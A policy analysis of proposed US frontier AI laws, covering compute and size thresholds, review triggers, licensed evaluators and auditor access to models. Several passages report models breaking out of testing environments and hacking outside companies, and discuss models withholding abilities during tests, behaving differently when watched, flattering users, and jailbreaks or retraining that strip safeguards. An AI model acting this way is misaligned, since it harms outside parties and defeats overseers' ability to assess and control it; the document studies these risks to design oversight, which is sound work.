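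Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold more gradually. If, for illustration, they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1×10²⁵ in two years and drop below the EU's threshold soon afterward. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluator METR found signs of faster progress. Using OpenAI's data on how well its base models predict text, METR calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas under standard scaling laws the decline would be expected to slow. OpenAI may therefore be getting more from each operation, although these are one company's figures and larger training runs may explain part of the change.

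Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise them but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, points out. Yet the official must aim to include the models that present catastrophic risk and must consider advances in efficiency, which would often call for a lower threshold.

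One reasonable argument for the one-way rule is that it keeps an agency from extending its authority to ever smaller companies. Another is that a model at today's frontier may be unremarkable in three years, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. But Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations that turned out to be good at helping people make weapons. Letting officials designate individual models on published evidence would avoid this without lowering the threshold for everyone.

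### The developer's size

Above the compute threshold, the July bill sorts developers by revenue and by spending on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, summaries of risks from internal use |
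| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as "risk-based," with requirements that depend on the developer's size. Size is a much better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its model is. On chips that perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that cost, but a company could still build a frontier model for far less than $1 billion and never face an audit.

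A developer must also meet both the revenue and the spending tests to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier with startups. This description fits well-funded laboratories that have sold little so far. It also fits some developers that give away their model weights, since free models bring in little revenue. The revenue test is therefore most lenient for these open-weight developers, even though their mistaken releases are the hardest to reverse.

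A company could also use accounting to stay below a threshold. The bill counts spending on training, modification, security and evaluation as AI development spending, but it doesn't mention running models for customers, so a company could assign more of a shared data center's costs to that use. Splitting into separate companies would help less, because the bill adds in affiliates' figures. However, the definition of an affiliate refers only to companies connected "through an intermediary," so read literally it leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and sponsors could fix it in a few words.

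The July version improved on the sponsors' June draft, which required more than $50 million in revenue even to count as an ordinary frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Trahan's revised bill may change the figures again, but until its full text is out, the July bill is the most reliable guide to the exact tiers.

Anthropic proposes a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a different size test, which a company would meet with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. A laboratory with no customers would therefore still meet the test if it spent enough on research and development. A company below both figures would be exempt however powerful its model, so neither proposal is broader in every case.

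| Hypothetical developer | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model at 9.6×10²⁵; spends $2 billion a year; $40 million in revenue | Not covered | Covered |
| Same company after reinforcement learning, at 1.06×10²⁶ | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Model at 1.06×10²⁶; spends $200 million in total; $40 million in revenue | Lowest tier | Not covered |

Anthropic's proposal is more credible because its rules would apply to Anthropic. But the company also has an interest in where the threshold falls, since a lower one would cover large rivals that train more cheaply. On the merits, Anthropic's compute threshold is better suited to falling training costs, and the FRONTIER Act is right not to exempt small companies altogether.

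### Measured abilities and official designation

A law could instead cover any model that passes a test of dangerous ability. This targets the danger most directly and would catch a distilled model that a computing-power threshold would miss. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and testing every model would waste most of the effort on harmless ones. If developers run the tests, a careless one may never discover that its model qualifies, and a dishonest one can give the model too few attempts or withhold the tools it needs to succeed. The choice of tests also determines which dangers trigger review. The June executive order, for example, focuses only on hacking.

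Official designation, which the EU's rules and the June order both use, handles surprises better. But officials can't designate a model they haven't heard of, and companies can lobby against designation. Officials can also misuse the power against a company they dislike, so designation needs the same due process as a decision to block a model.

These methods work better together than alone. Regulators can use computing power to determine who must notify the government and run a standard set of screening tests, because developers can calculate it early. Regulators can then use the test results to decide which models need a full review, and use designation for the exceptions. Company size is most useful for setting fees and paperwork, so that a small company with a dangerous model goes through a cheaper process but is still examined.

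### Release and later changes

Once a law covers a model, some event has to start the review. The July FRONTIER Act treats four events as follows:

| Event | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| First release | Publish a transparency report by the day of release |
| Substantial modification | Publish a new report by the day the modified model goes out |
| Release of weights | The same as for any other substantial modification |
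| Start of internal use | No separate filing; large developers normally summarize the risks every three months |

The time of a model's first release can be unclear because companies often let a few partners try it early. Under the bill, giving a model to outsiders mainly for "developing or evaluating" it isn't deployment, so a developer could call a large preview program an evaluation and postpone its report. The exemption is necessary because hiring an outside tester would otherwise count as release, but it should limit how many people can use the model and for what. The bill does better with confidential releases to selected customers for security reasons. The developer can delay publication but must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time those customers get access.

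Developers keep changing their models after release. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include adding a new feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights. The definition is circular, because a developer may have to assess the risk to find out whether it needs an assessment. It also refers to how the model is deployed, so it is unclear whether it covers further training that makes the model more capable without changing its interface. The developer might have to treat the retrained model as a new one, or might call it a routine update.

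The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the post in a single line and authorizes no money for it, whereas the June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. A new office without its own budget may well produce criteria as vague as the statute.

Computing power is a less reliable trigger for reviewing modifications than for reviewing new models. In the worked example, reinforcement learning adds only about 10% to the total, and a much smaller amount of training focused on hacking could still greatly improve that skill. Repeating a short set of dangerous-ability tests after each significant update would be more reliable. Each update should be compared with the last version that reviewers examined, because otherwise a developer could make ten small changes that each look trivial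 compared with the previous version.

Updates should not all need a full re-review, because that would fill the queue with minor changes and could delay repairs. When Anthropic built a classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon had found in June, a compulsory wait would have forced it to either run the model with a known weakness or keep it shut down longer. Changes that only strengthen safeguards should take effect immediately, with a notice to the reviewer, but changes that weaken safeguards or give the model new powers to act should be tested first.

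### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights should trigger a separate review, even if reviewers have already cleared the model as an online service. The first review may have depended on safeguards that no longer hold once the weights are public, so the second should test the model without its filters and after cheap retraining meant to undo its refusals.

The July bill's emergency orders wouldn't make up for a missed review. They cover versions that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, but they don't bind people who have no connection to the developer.

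Published weights have large benefits. Researchers can study a model without its developer's permission, and small companies can adapt it without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices. These benefits support reviewing only the strongest models, once and promptly, but not the revenue test, which would let a developer avoid the upper tiers by giving its best model away.

The rules must also specify who is responsible when another company modifies a published model. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and the modifications that "the developer" makes. On one reading, a startup that spends $1,000 fine-tuning a published frontier model becomes a frontier developer and must write a transparency report. A report would be excessive for a translation tool but sensible for a version trained to carry out cyberattacks. Whether the requirement applies to these companies should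 therefore depend on what the modification adds or removes.

### Incidents before release

Events from July to September 2026 contradict the assumption behind triggering review at release, which is that a model poses little danger until outsiders can use it. One of the country's most advanced AI systems escaped its developer's testing environment the same week the FRONTIER Act came out on July 23, according to a statement in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

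Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

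These incidents show that a test can harm people outside the company, whatever the model's release status. Anthropic had released one of the models, Mythos 5, to trusted organizations in June, so the incidents don't show that unreleased models are especially dangerous. A review triggered by internal deployment could also come too late, because developers test a model before they use it for real work.

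OpenAI appears to regard the research stage as risky. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These are OpenAI's own checks, so they aren't mandatory review, but they suggest that a large developer can work with more than one checkpoint.

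The incidents create an awkward problem for supporters of mandatory review, because more review means more tests of dangerous abilities, some in government or private laboratories with less experience containing these models. Containment rules should therefore apply before the first such test and to every organization that runs one. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking containment language after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

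The definition of a frontier model could also leave a gap. The July bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the worked example wouldn't reach that total until 40% of the way through reinforcement learning. If it escaped from a test before then, its developer could argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model and that the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control didn't apply. Applying the threshold to the planned total would close this gap, much as the EU already requires notice once a developer knows that its model will pass the threshold.

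### Does covering internal use intrude on research?

Developers have a serious objection to rules that begin this early. Researchers train many experimental versions of a model, and most of them only answer test questions before being deleted. If each one needed approval, all work would slow down, including safety research, and reviewers would spend their time on models that had already been deleted. Outsiders would also learn about products and methods that competitors would like to copy.

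This is a good argument against approving experiments one by one, but a weak argument against containment rules. Governments set safety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and scientists there still choose most of their own research questions. An AI developer could likewise meet a general standard for isolating its tests, undergo occasional inspections, and run as many experiments as it liked within those limits.

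Internal deployment needs its own trigger, because a model used for real work inside the company can affect the company's systems and later models. Anthropic's proposal lists automated AI research among its four catastrophic risks because it could amplify the other three, which are biology, hacking and loss of control. Developers do most of this research internally, so a government power to block "deployment" would address the risk directly only if it covered internal use.

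Congress has already moved partly in this direction. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, developers' safety frameworks under the June draft would have covered the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. The July bill adds IVO assessment of internal risks at the largest companies. But if a developer starts using a model just after sending its quarterly summary, the model could write the company's code for almost three months before the next summary is due. With a short notice on the first day, officials would know the model was in use, and no one would be delayed.

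Exempting internal use from review would also give developers a reason to keep their strongest models in-house. A conglomerate could offer a model to 200,000 employees without a review, while a startup with 200 outside customers would need one. The public would know less about the most capable models, and companies that used them privately would gain an advantage over those that released them.

A notice places little burden on a developer, but a compulsory wait before internal use could delay every later project, including work on safeguards. The SAFE AI Act draft would risk this delay by having the government test models before internal deployment. This requirement would be easier to defend if it applied only to models that had shown dangerous abilities in screening tests and would have access to outside systems or to the code and computers used to train their successors.

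## Evaluators: government, licensed private bodies or developers

Testing models at more stages takes more evaluators, but very few people know how to test whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen or break into a company's network. Many of those people work for the developers who would be reviewed. A law can assign the testing to government staff, to government-licensed private organizations, or to the developers themselves, with outsiders checking their work.

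| | Government staff | Licensed private bodies | Developers with outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Best on weapons; struggles to match industry pay | Can pay more, but few such bodies exist | Best on the developer's own model |
| Independence from the developer | High, apart from staff who move between the two | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Low |
| Speed | A queue forms when releases coincide | Can add staff, but needs time to get started | Fastest |
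| Classified knowledge | Available once staff have clearance | Only if agencies share it | Only if agencies share it |
| Political pressure | Direct | Indirect, through the license | Little during testing |

### CAISI and the UK institute

CAISI opened under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and focused it on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it can't require developers to submit a model or stop them from releasing one.

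CAISI's work shows that government testers can find flaws that a rich developer has missed. OpenAI described an example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But people were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws, so early access alone didn't keep users from being exposed to them.

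CAISI does this on the $15 million budget that Sexton reported. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, doesn't mention CAISI and gives the main duties to a new Under Secretary.

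A larger budget wouldn't solve the staffing problem by itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) considers what CAISI could do with about $100 million a year. Computing power would be a minor constraint, because running a finished model takes little of it compared with training one. Hiring scarce experts and building classified computing facilities would be harder. Special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap with industry. The best candidates have also worked for the developers and may want to go back, so Khan calls for recusal rules and cooling-off periods. CAISI had lost two leading figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, by the summer of 2026.

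The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, roughly six times CAISI's budget, and more than 100 technical staff. In its first two years it tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but this took increasing effort. They needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This is good evidence that a public body can attract people with the necessary skills and measure whether safeguards are improving.

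The UK institute has no power to block a release either, which may have helped it. Developers have less reason to resist a tester that can't stop their launch, and politicians have less reason to pressure it. A body whose findings decided launches would probably face more resistance from developers and more political pressure.

Government evaluators have the clearest advantage on questions that involve classified information. A developer without clearance can't know exactly which facts about nuclear weapons are dangerous. Anthropic therefore built its filter for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US arsenal. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put its whole testing program inside the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That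 makes sense for nuclear risks. It makes less sense for hacking, which the NSA knows more about, or for testing whether a model deceives its operators, where no agency has secret knowledge to draw on.

Whichever organization they work for, testers would need clearances and channels for receiving other agencies' data. Khan finds that these don't yet exist in usable form and suspects that sharing the intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

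### How many evaluators the government would need

If a law covered 30 releases a year and each review took six evaluators five weeks, the reviews would take 900 person-weeks a year. At 45 working weeks a year, that is 20 full-time evaluators. At an assumed $400,000 each per year, they would cost $8 million, a little over half of CAISI's present budget. Computing, secure facilities and laboratory trials would add much more. At the illustrative $5 million per review used earlier, 30 reviews would cost $150 million a year.

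Twenty evaluators could staff three reviews at a time, which would be enough only if releases arrived evenly. If the 30 releases fell at random through the year, an average of 2.9 reviews would be under way at once, but the number would exceed three about a third of the time. The office would need 36 evaluators, enough for six simultaneous reviews, to reduce the shortage to about 3% of the time. Even 36 may be too few, because rivals often launch within days of each other.

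The number of specialists is a tighter limit. If every team needs one biologist for the full five weeks, the office needs at least four biologists, and with only four it would fall behind if one left for a developer. The UK institute's experience also suggests that 36 is a minimum, since it tested about 15 models a year with more than 100 technical staff, although many of them do research instead of testing new models.

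Still, Congress could easily pay for 36 evaluators. Finding 36 good ones would be harder, and private bodies would have to recruit from the same pool.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act draft would place evaluators inside the companies. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that the purpose was to bring in "an outside set of eyes."

An evaluator who works at a company all year learns how its systems fit together and can prepare tests before a model is finished, which would shorten the review after training ends. The evaluator might also notice that the developer had quietly retrained a model or stopped running a test that used to give bad results. Someone who sees only the finished model and a report could easily miss both.

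The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a similar arrangement for decades. It stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Placing two inspectors at each of five AI developers would take only ten people. They couldn't run full reviews alone, so the government would also need the central testing team.

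Rotating evaluators between companies would be more awkward in AI than rotating inspectors between plants is in nuclear power. One plant gains little from learning how another runs its reactor, but an evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Google would know OpenAI's unreleased methods. Longer postings would protect those secrets but give evaluators more time to adopt the company's point of view. A reasonable compromise would be for evaluators to spend a year on the central team between companies, after which much of what they knew would be out of date.

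Embedded staff would also give the government a continuous view of a company's plans, customers and internal disputes. The law should limit their reports to safety matters, which is especially important when the company and the White House are on bad terms.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators

The July FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs). To get a license, an organization must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

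Once one of the very largest developers has retained it, the IVO assesses the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. The process works as follows:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This makes it harder for the developer to soften a finding before officials see it.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations.
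3. The IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. The developer sends the government its response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of receiving the original report.

If later information undermines a favorable finding, the IVO must issue a new report within seven days. It has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, but they start when it reaches its conclusion, not when it first sees a warning sign, so an IVO afraid of its client could delay the referral by continuing to study the problem. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar duty, but its 72 hours start when the evaluators complete their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They could complete it after they have already reached a conclusion about the risk.

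The FRONTIER Act's standard for passing a model is a bigger problem. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The benefits and the risk are both very hard to estimate, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer that could choose between them would prefer the one that passed its model. How much catastrophic risk the public should accept is also a political question, so Congress or the Under Secretary should set the limit and leave IVOs to judge whether a model stays within it.

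The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license on any of these grounds:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that badly impaired its work
- a change has compromised its independence
- a model that it verified lacks acceptable precautions
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed in its other duties under the bill

The ground about verified models gives an IVO a good reason to be strict, because it can keep its license only by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. An IVO might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, which would protect its license but make the serious warnings hard to find.

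Revocation is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. There is a reasonable argument for some protection, because a small organization could never insure against claims for a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill also protects an IVO that was careless. Capping liability at an amount insurers would cover would let organizations enter the market while still making them pay for carelessness.

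Developers might not have to retain an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules, and even if they licensed an IVO the next day, developers would have another year to retain one. If no qualified organization applied, the requirement would never take effect. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, so its sponsors evidently see a risk that there will be too few or that they won't be independent enough.

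The government would still need to hire experts if private bodies did the evaluations. Staff in the Under Secretary's office would have to tell a good testing plan from a bad one, decide when a method is obsolete, and understand an urgent referral well enough to advise the Secretary. Without that expertise, the office would license evaluators based on how impressive their applications looked.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but it requires approval before release. A slow IVO would hold up its client's launch, which would increase the pressure to finish quickly and favorably. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps "Independent Evaluation" in its full name, as Targeted News Service reported, but we would need its full text to see any changes to the licensing rules.

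### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The July bill bars developers and their annual compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The section on IVOs has no such rules and leaves conflicts of interest to future regulations. The developer retains the IVO, so presumably the developer would also choose and pay it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results."

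That condition prevents only the crudest influence, because an evaluator with a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of how much this incentive matters and what can be done about it.

Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into a group of 233 with new audit rules and a group of 240 that kept the old ones. The experiment ran for two years, and the new rules changed four things:

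- The experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants no longer chose them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called backchecking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters.

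Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported much more honestly for the plants in the new system, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' personal honesty. It is less clear which of the changes had the largest effect, because the first three began together.

Private evaluators could face even more pressure than the auditors in Gujarat did, because there are only about five developers. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory could find another, but developers would know that an IVO with two clients would lose half its income if one left.

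Central payment would be easy to copy. The government could charge developers a fee and use it to pay evaluators. If 30 reviews cost $150 million a year, five developers would pay an average of $30 million each, about 0.9% of yearly AI spending at the bill's top threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, already takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. But METR needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so central payment has to come with a right of access.

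Random assignment would be harder to copy. If there were only three IVOs, for example, a random draw might assign a model with worrying biological abilities to the one that specializes in hacking. The government could still choose the IVO, rotate it after a few years, and forbid the developer to dismiss it. These measures would break the link between a favorable report and the next contract, which is the main purpose of random assignment.

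Backchecking would work for some AI tests but not others. A second team can rerun an AI test and check the score, just as an engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. But an evaluator can also go easy on a developer by giving up early on drawing out a dangerous ability, without reporting any false numbers. To detect that, the second team would have to try to draw out the ability itself. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" findings. Requiring them for a random share of tests would be better, because no IVO could then count on escaping a check.

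Accuracy bonuses are the least suitable part of the experiment for AI. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, so a bonus for matching a second team's results might reward evaluators for sharing the same mistaken assumptions.

### Developers as evaluators and the 737 MAX

A developer knows its own model better than any outsider and can test it throughout training. A regime that ignored those tests would waste scarce experts' time on repeating them. But the developer also decides what to look for and what to disclose. In the September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition complained that AI companies had withheld information about losing control of unreleased models.

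Aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' own engineers for decades, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could never employ enough people to check every part of every aircraft. Since 2009, large manufacturers such as Boeing have run internal units whose employees approve designs on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturers selected, paid and managed these employees.

The system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and extended it to low-speed flight. The FAA group that set pilot training didn't know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before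 two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft also described pressure inside Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the employees who do this work, prohibited managers from interfering with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

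Delegation can work. No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, and the aircraft they flew were approved under a system that relied heavily on delegation. But much of an aircraft is familiar and covered by detailed FAA standards, so the agency can leave those parts to the manufacturer and concentrate on what is new. AI regulators have few tested standards, and the abilities that worry them most are usually new.

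The MCAS case is especially relevant to models that change during a review. Officials assessed one version while Boeing was building a more powerful one. An AI developer that retrained a model after the evaluators had finished could create the same problem without deceiving anybody. Developers' test results should therefore identify the exact version tested, and a named employee should certify that the released version is the same or list the differences. That employee needs protection from retaliation, since the certificate may delay a launch that everyone else in the company wants.

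The practical case for delegation is also weaker for frontier AI than it was in aviation. The FAA had far more parts and designs to approve than its staff could handle, while a frontier AI regime might have 30 releases a year to review.

### Does having so few developers favor government testing?

Khan argues that the US government could test frontier models itself, because there are only roughly five frontier developers. The government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services that federal agencies buy because there are too many services for officials to assess themselves. For frontier models, the government might also get started sooner than a new private industry could, and no evaluator would depend on a developer for income.

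The capacity example supports this argument if most updates get a short test. If each of the 30 releases had three significant updates, and every update needed a full review, the office would need 80 evaluators instead of 20, and more if releases coincided. If two people could check an update in a week, it would need only 24, again without allowing for overlap. Khan accepts that growth in model versions and internal deployments could justify a mix of public and private testing.

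The best reply is that if one government office tests every model, a president who wants to punish a company or help its rival needs to influence only that office. Reviews of five companies also produce too few decisions to reveal a pattern of favoritism. After the Fable 5 directive, outsiders couldn't tell whether the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic had affected its judgment, and a government testing monopoly would make such suspicions harder to confirm or rule out.

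Licensing private evaluators would reduce this danger less than its supporters might hope. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes the licenses. An official could threaten an IVO by suggesting that its methods were becoming obsolete. To revoke the license, the official would need a formal finding, which other IVOs could dispute in public. These requirements make misuse harder and more visible, but an IVO with one license and two clients is still vulnerable.

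Congress could give the head of a government testing institute a fixed term, although US courts have become skeptical of laws that limit the president's power to fire officials. A second set of results would be a more dependable safeguard. Government staff could run the tests that need classified knowledge. Private evaluators, assigned by the government and paid from a central fund, could run many of the others and repeat a random fifth of the government's unclassified tests. Both groups would send their results to the developer and the deciding official. If the government's results for one company were much worse than the private evaluators', the company could take that evidence to court.

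Repeating a fifth of the work would take about four more evaluators in the capacity example, which is feasible even when experts are scarce, though two complete teams for every model would not be. The government could also begin before private evaluators, because CAISI already has agreements with five developers and IVOs might not start for 18 months. Until they did, nobody outside the government could repeat its tests, so political misuse would be hardest to detect in the regime's first reviews.

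## Access, time and what the tests can show

A private evaluator can repeat the government's tests only with the same access to the model that the government had. Both teams could still miss a danger if the developer only let them type questions and read the answers. A law requiring pre-release review therefore has to specify what access developers must give reviewers, and for how long.

| Access | What it can help answer | Main protection |
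| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Can testers get the finished product to do something dangerous? | Secure accounts, with the test questions hidden from the developer |
| Versions with safeguards reduced | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A few named users and no connection to outside systems |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model lack an ability, or hold it back? | Confidentiality, because rivals could train on the traces |
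| Fine-tuning | Could cheap retraining bring out a hidden ability? | Retrained copies stay on the developer's servers |
| Weights and internals | Is there a problem that the answers don't reveal? | On-site work or secure hardware |
| Training records and staff | How did the developer build the model, and what else is it running? | Confidentiality agreements and redaction |

### Queries alone

In early 2024, outsiders who tested the leading models mostly sent prompts and read the replies, which is known as black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explained that this misses a lot because nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends on which ones the testers think of. When a product refuses a request, testers also can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, learned to refuse, or never received the request because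 a separate filter blocked it.

Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, using the weights of a different, openly available model. They used those weights to compute prompts that look like gibberish, then tried the prompts on the closed models. A tester who could only type questions would almost never have found such a prompt.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views queries more favorably, but considers them only the minimum for an informative audit. Testers can repeat prompts easily, and the replies are direct evidence about the system, however it works internally. This is a good reason to include query tests in every review. But relying on this evidence means assuming that the developer releases the version the reviewers tested and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

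### Looking behind the answers

Government testers already get more than query access to models. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and developers sometimes gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Testing a model without safeguards shows how much its safety depends on them. Suppose such a model gives a novice usable instructions for a dangerous procedure in 80 of 100 attempts, and the filters on the finished product stop 95% of those. Testers who query only the finished product will see four successes in 100 attempts, but the figure rises to 80 if an attacker finds a way around the filters or the developer publishes the weights.

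Reasoning traces are the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. When a model fails a hacking task, its trace can help testers tell whether it didn't know how to do the task, made a careless mistake, or worked out the answer and withheld it. But models don't always write down the reasoning that led to their answers, so a harmless trace is much weaker evidence than a worrying one.

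With fine-tuning access, reviewers can train the model further on examples of their own. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Reviewers need this access to run the retraining test before a developer releases the model's weights.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups fine-tuning with access to the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities make rare failures easier to find. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal, there is about a 74% chance that this will not happen in 300 separate attempts. A tester who can see the probabilities will find it with one prompt.

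Access to a model's internals lets reviewers study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of sample conversations would be. Reviewers could try the same method to check whether a model can distinguish a test from real use. These methods are promising but immature, and Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not yet tried full internal access to a closed model. A first law should therefore allow for such access without making release decisions depend on it.

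Reviewers can learn things from training records and interviews that they can't learn by testing a single model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Reviewers could correctly find that the flagship model is safe and miss a riskier one at the same company. Records of how the company used its chips can expose this omission. If the declared training runs add up to 2×10²⁶ operations but the chips performed 3×10²⁶, reviewers should ask what the rest were for.

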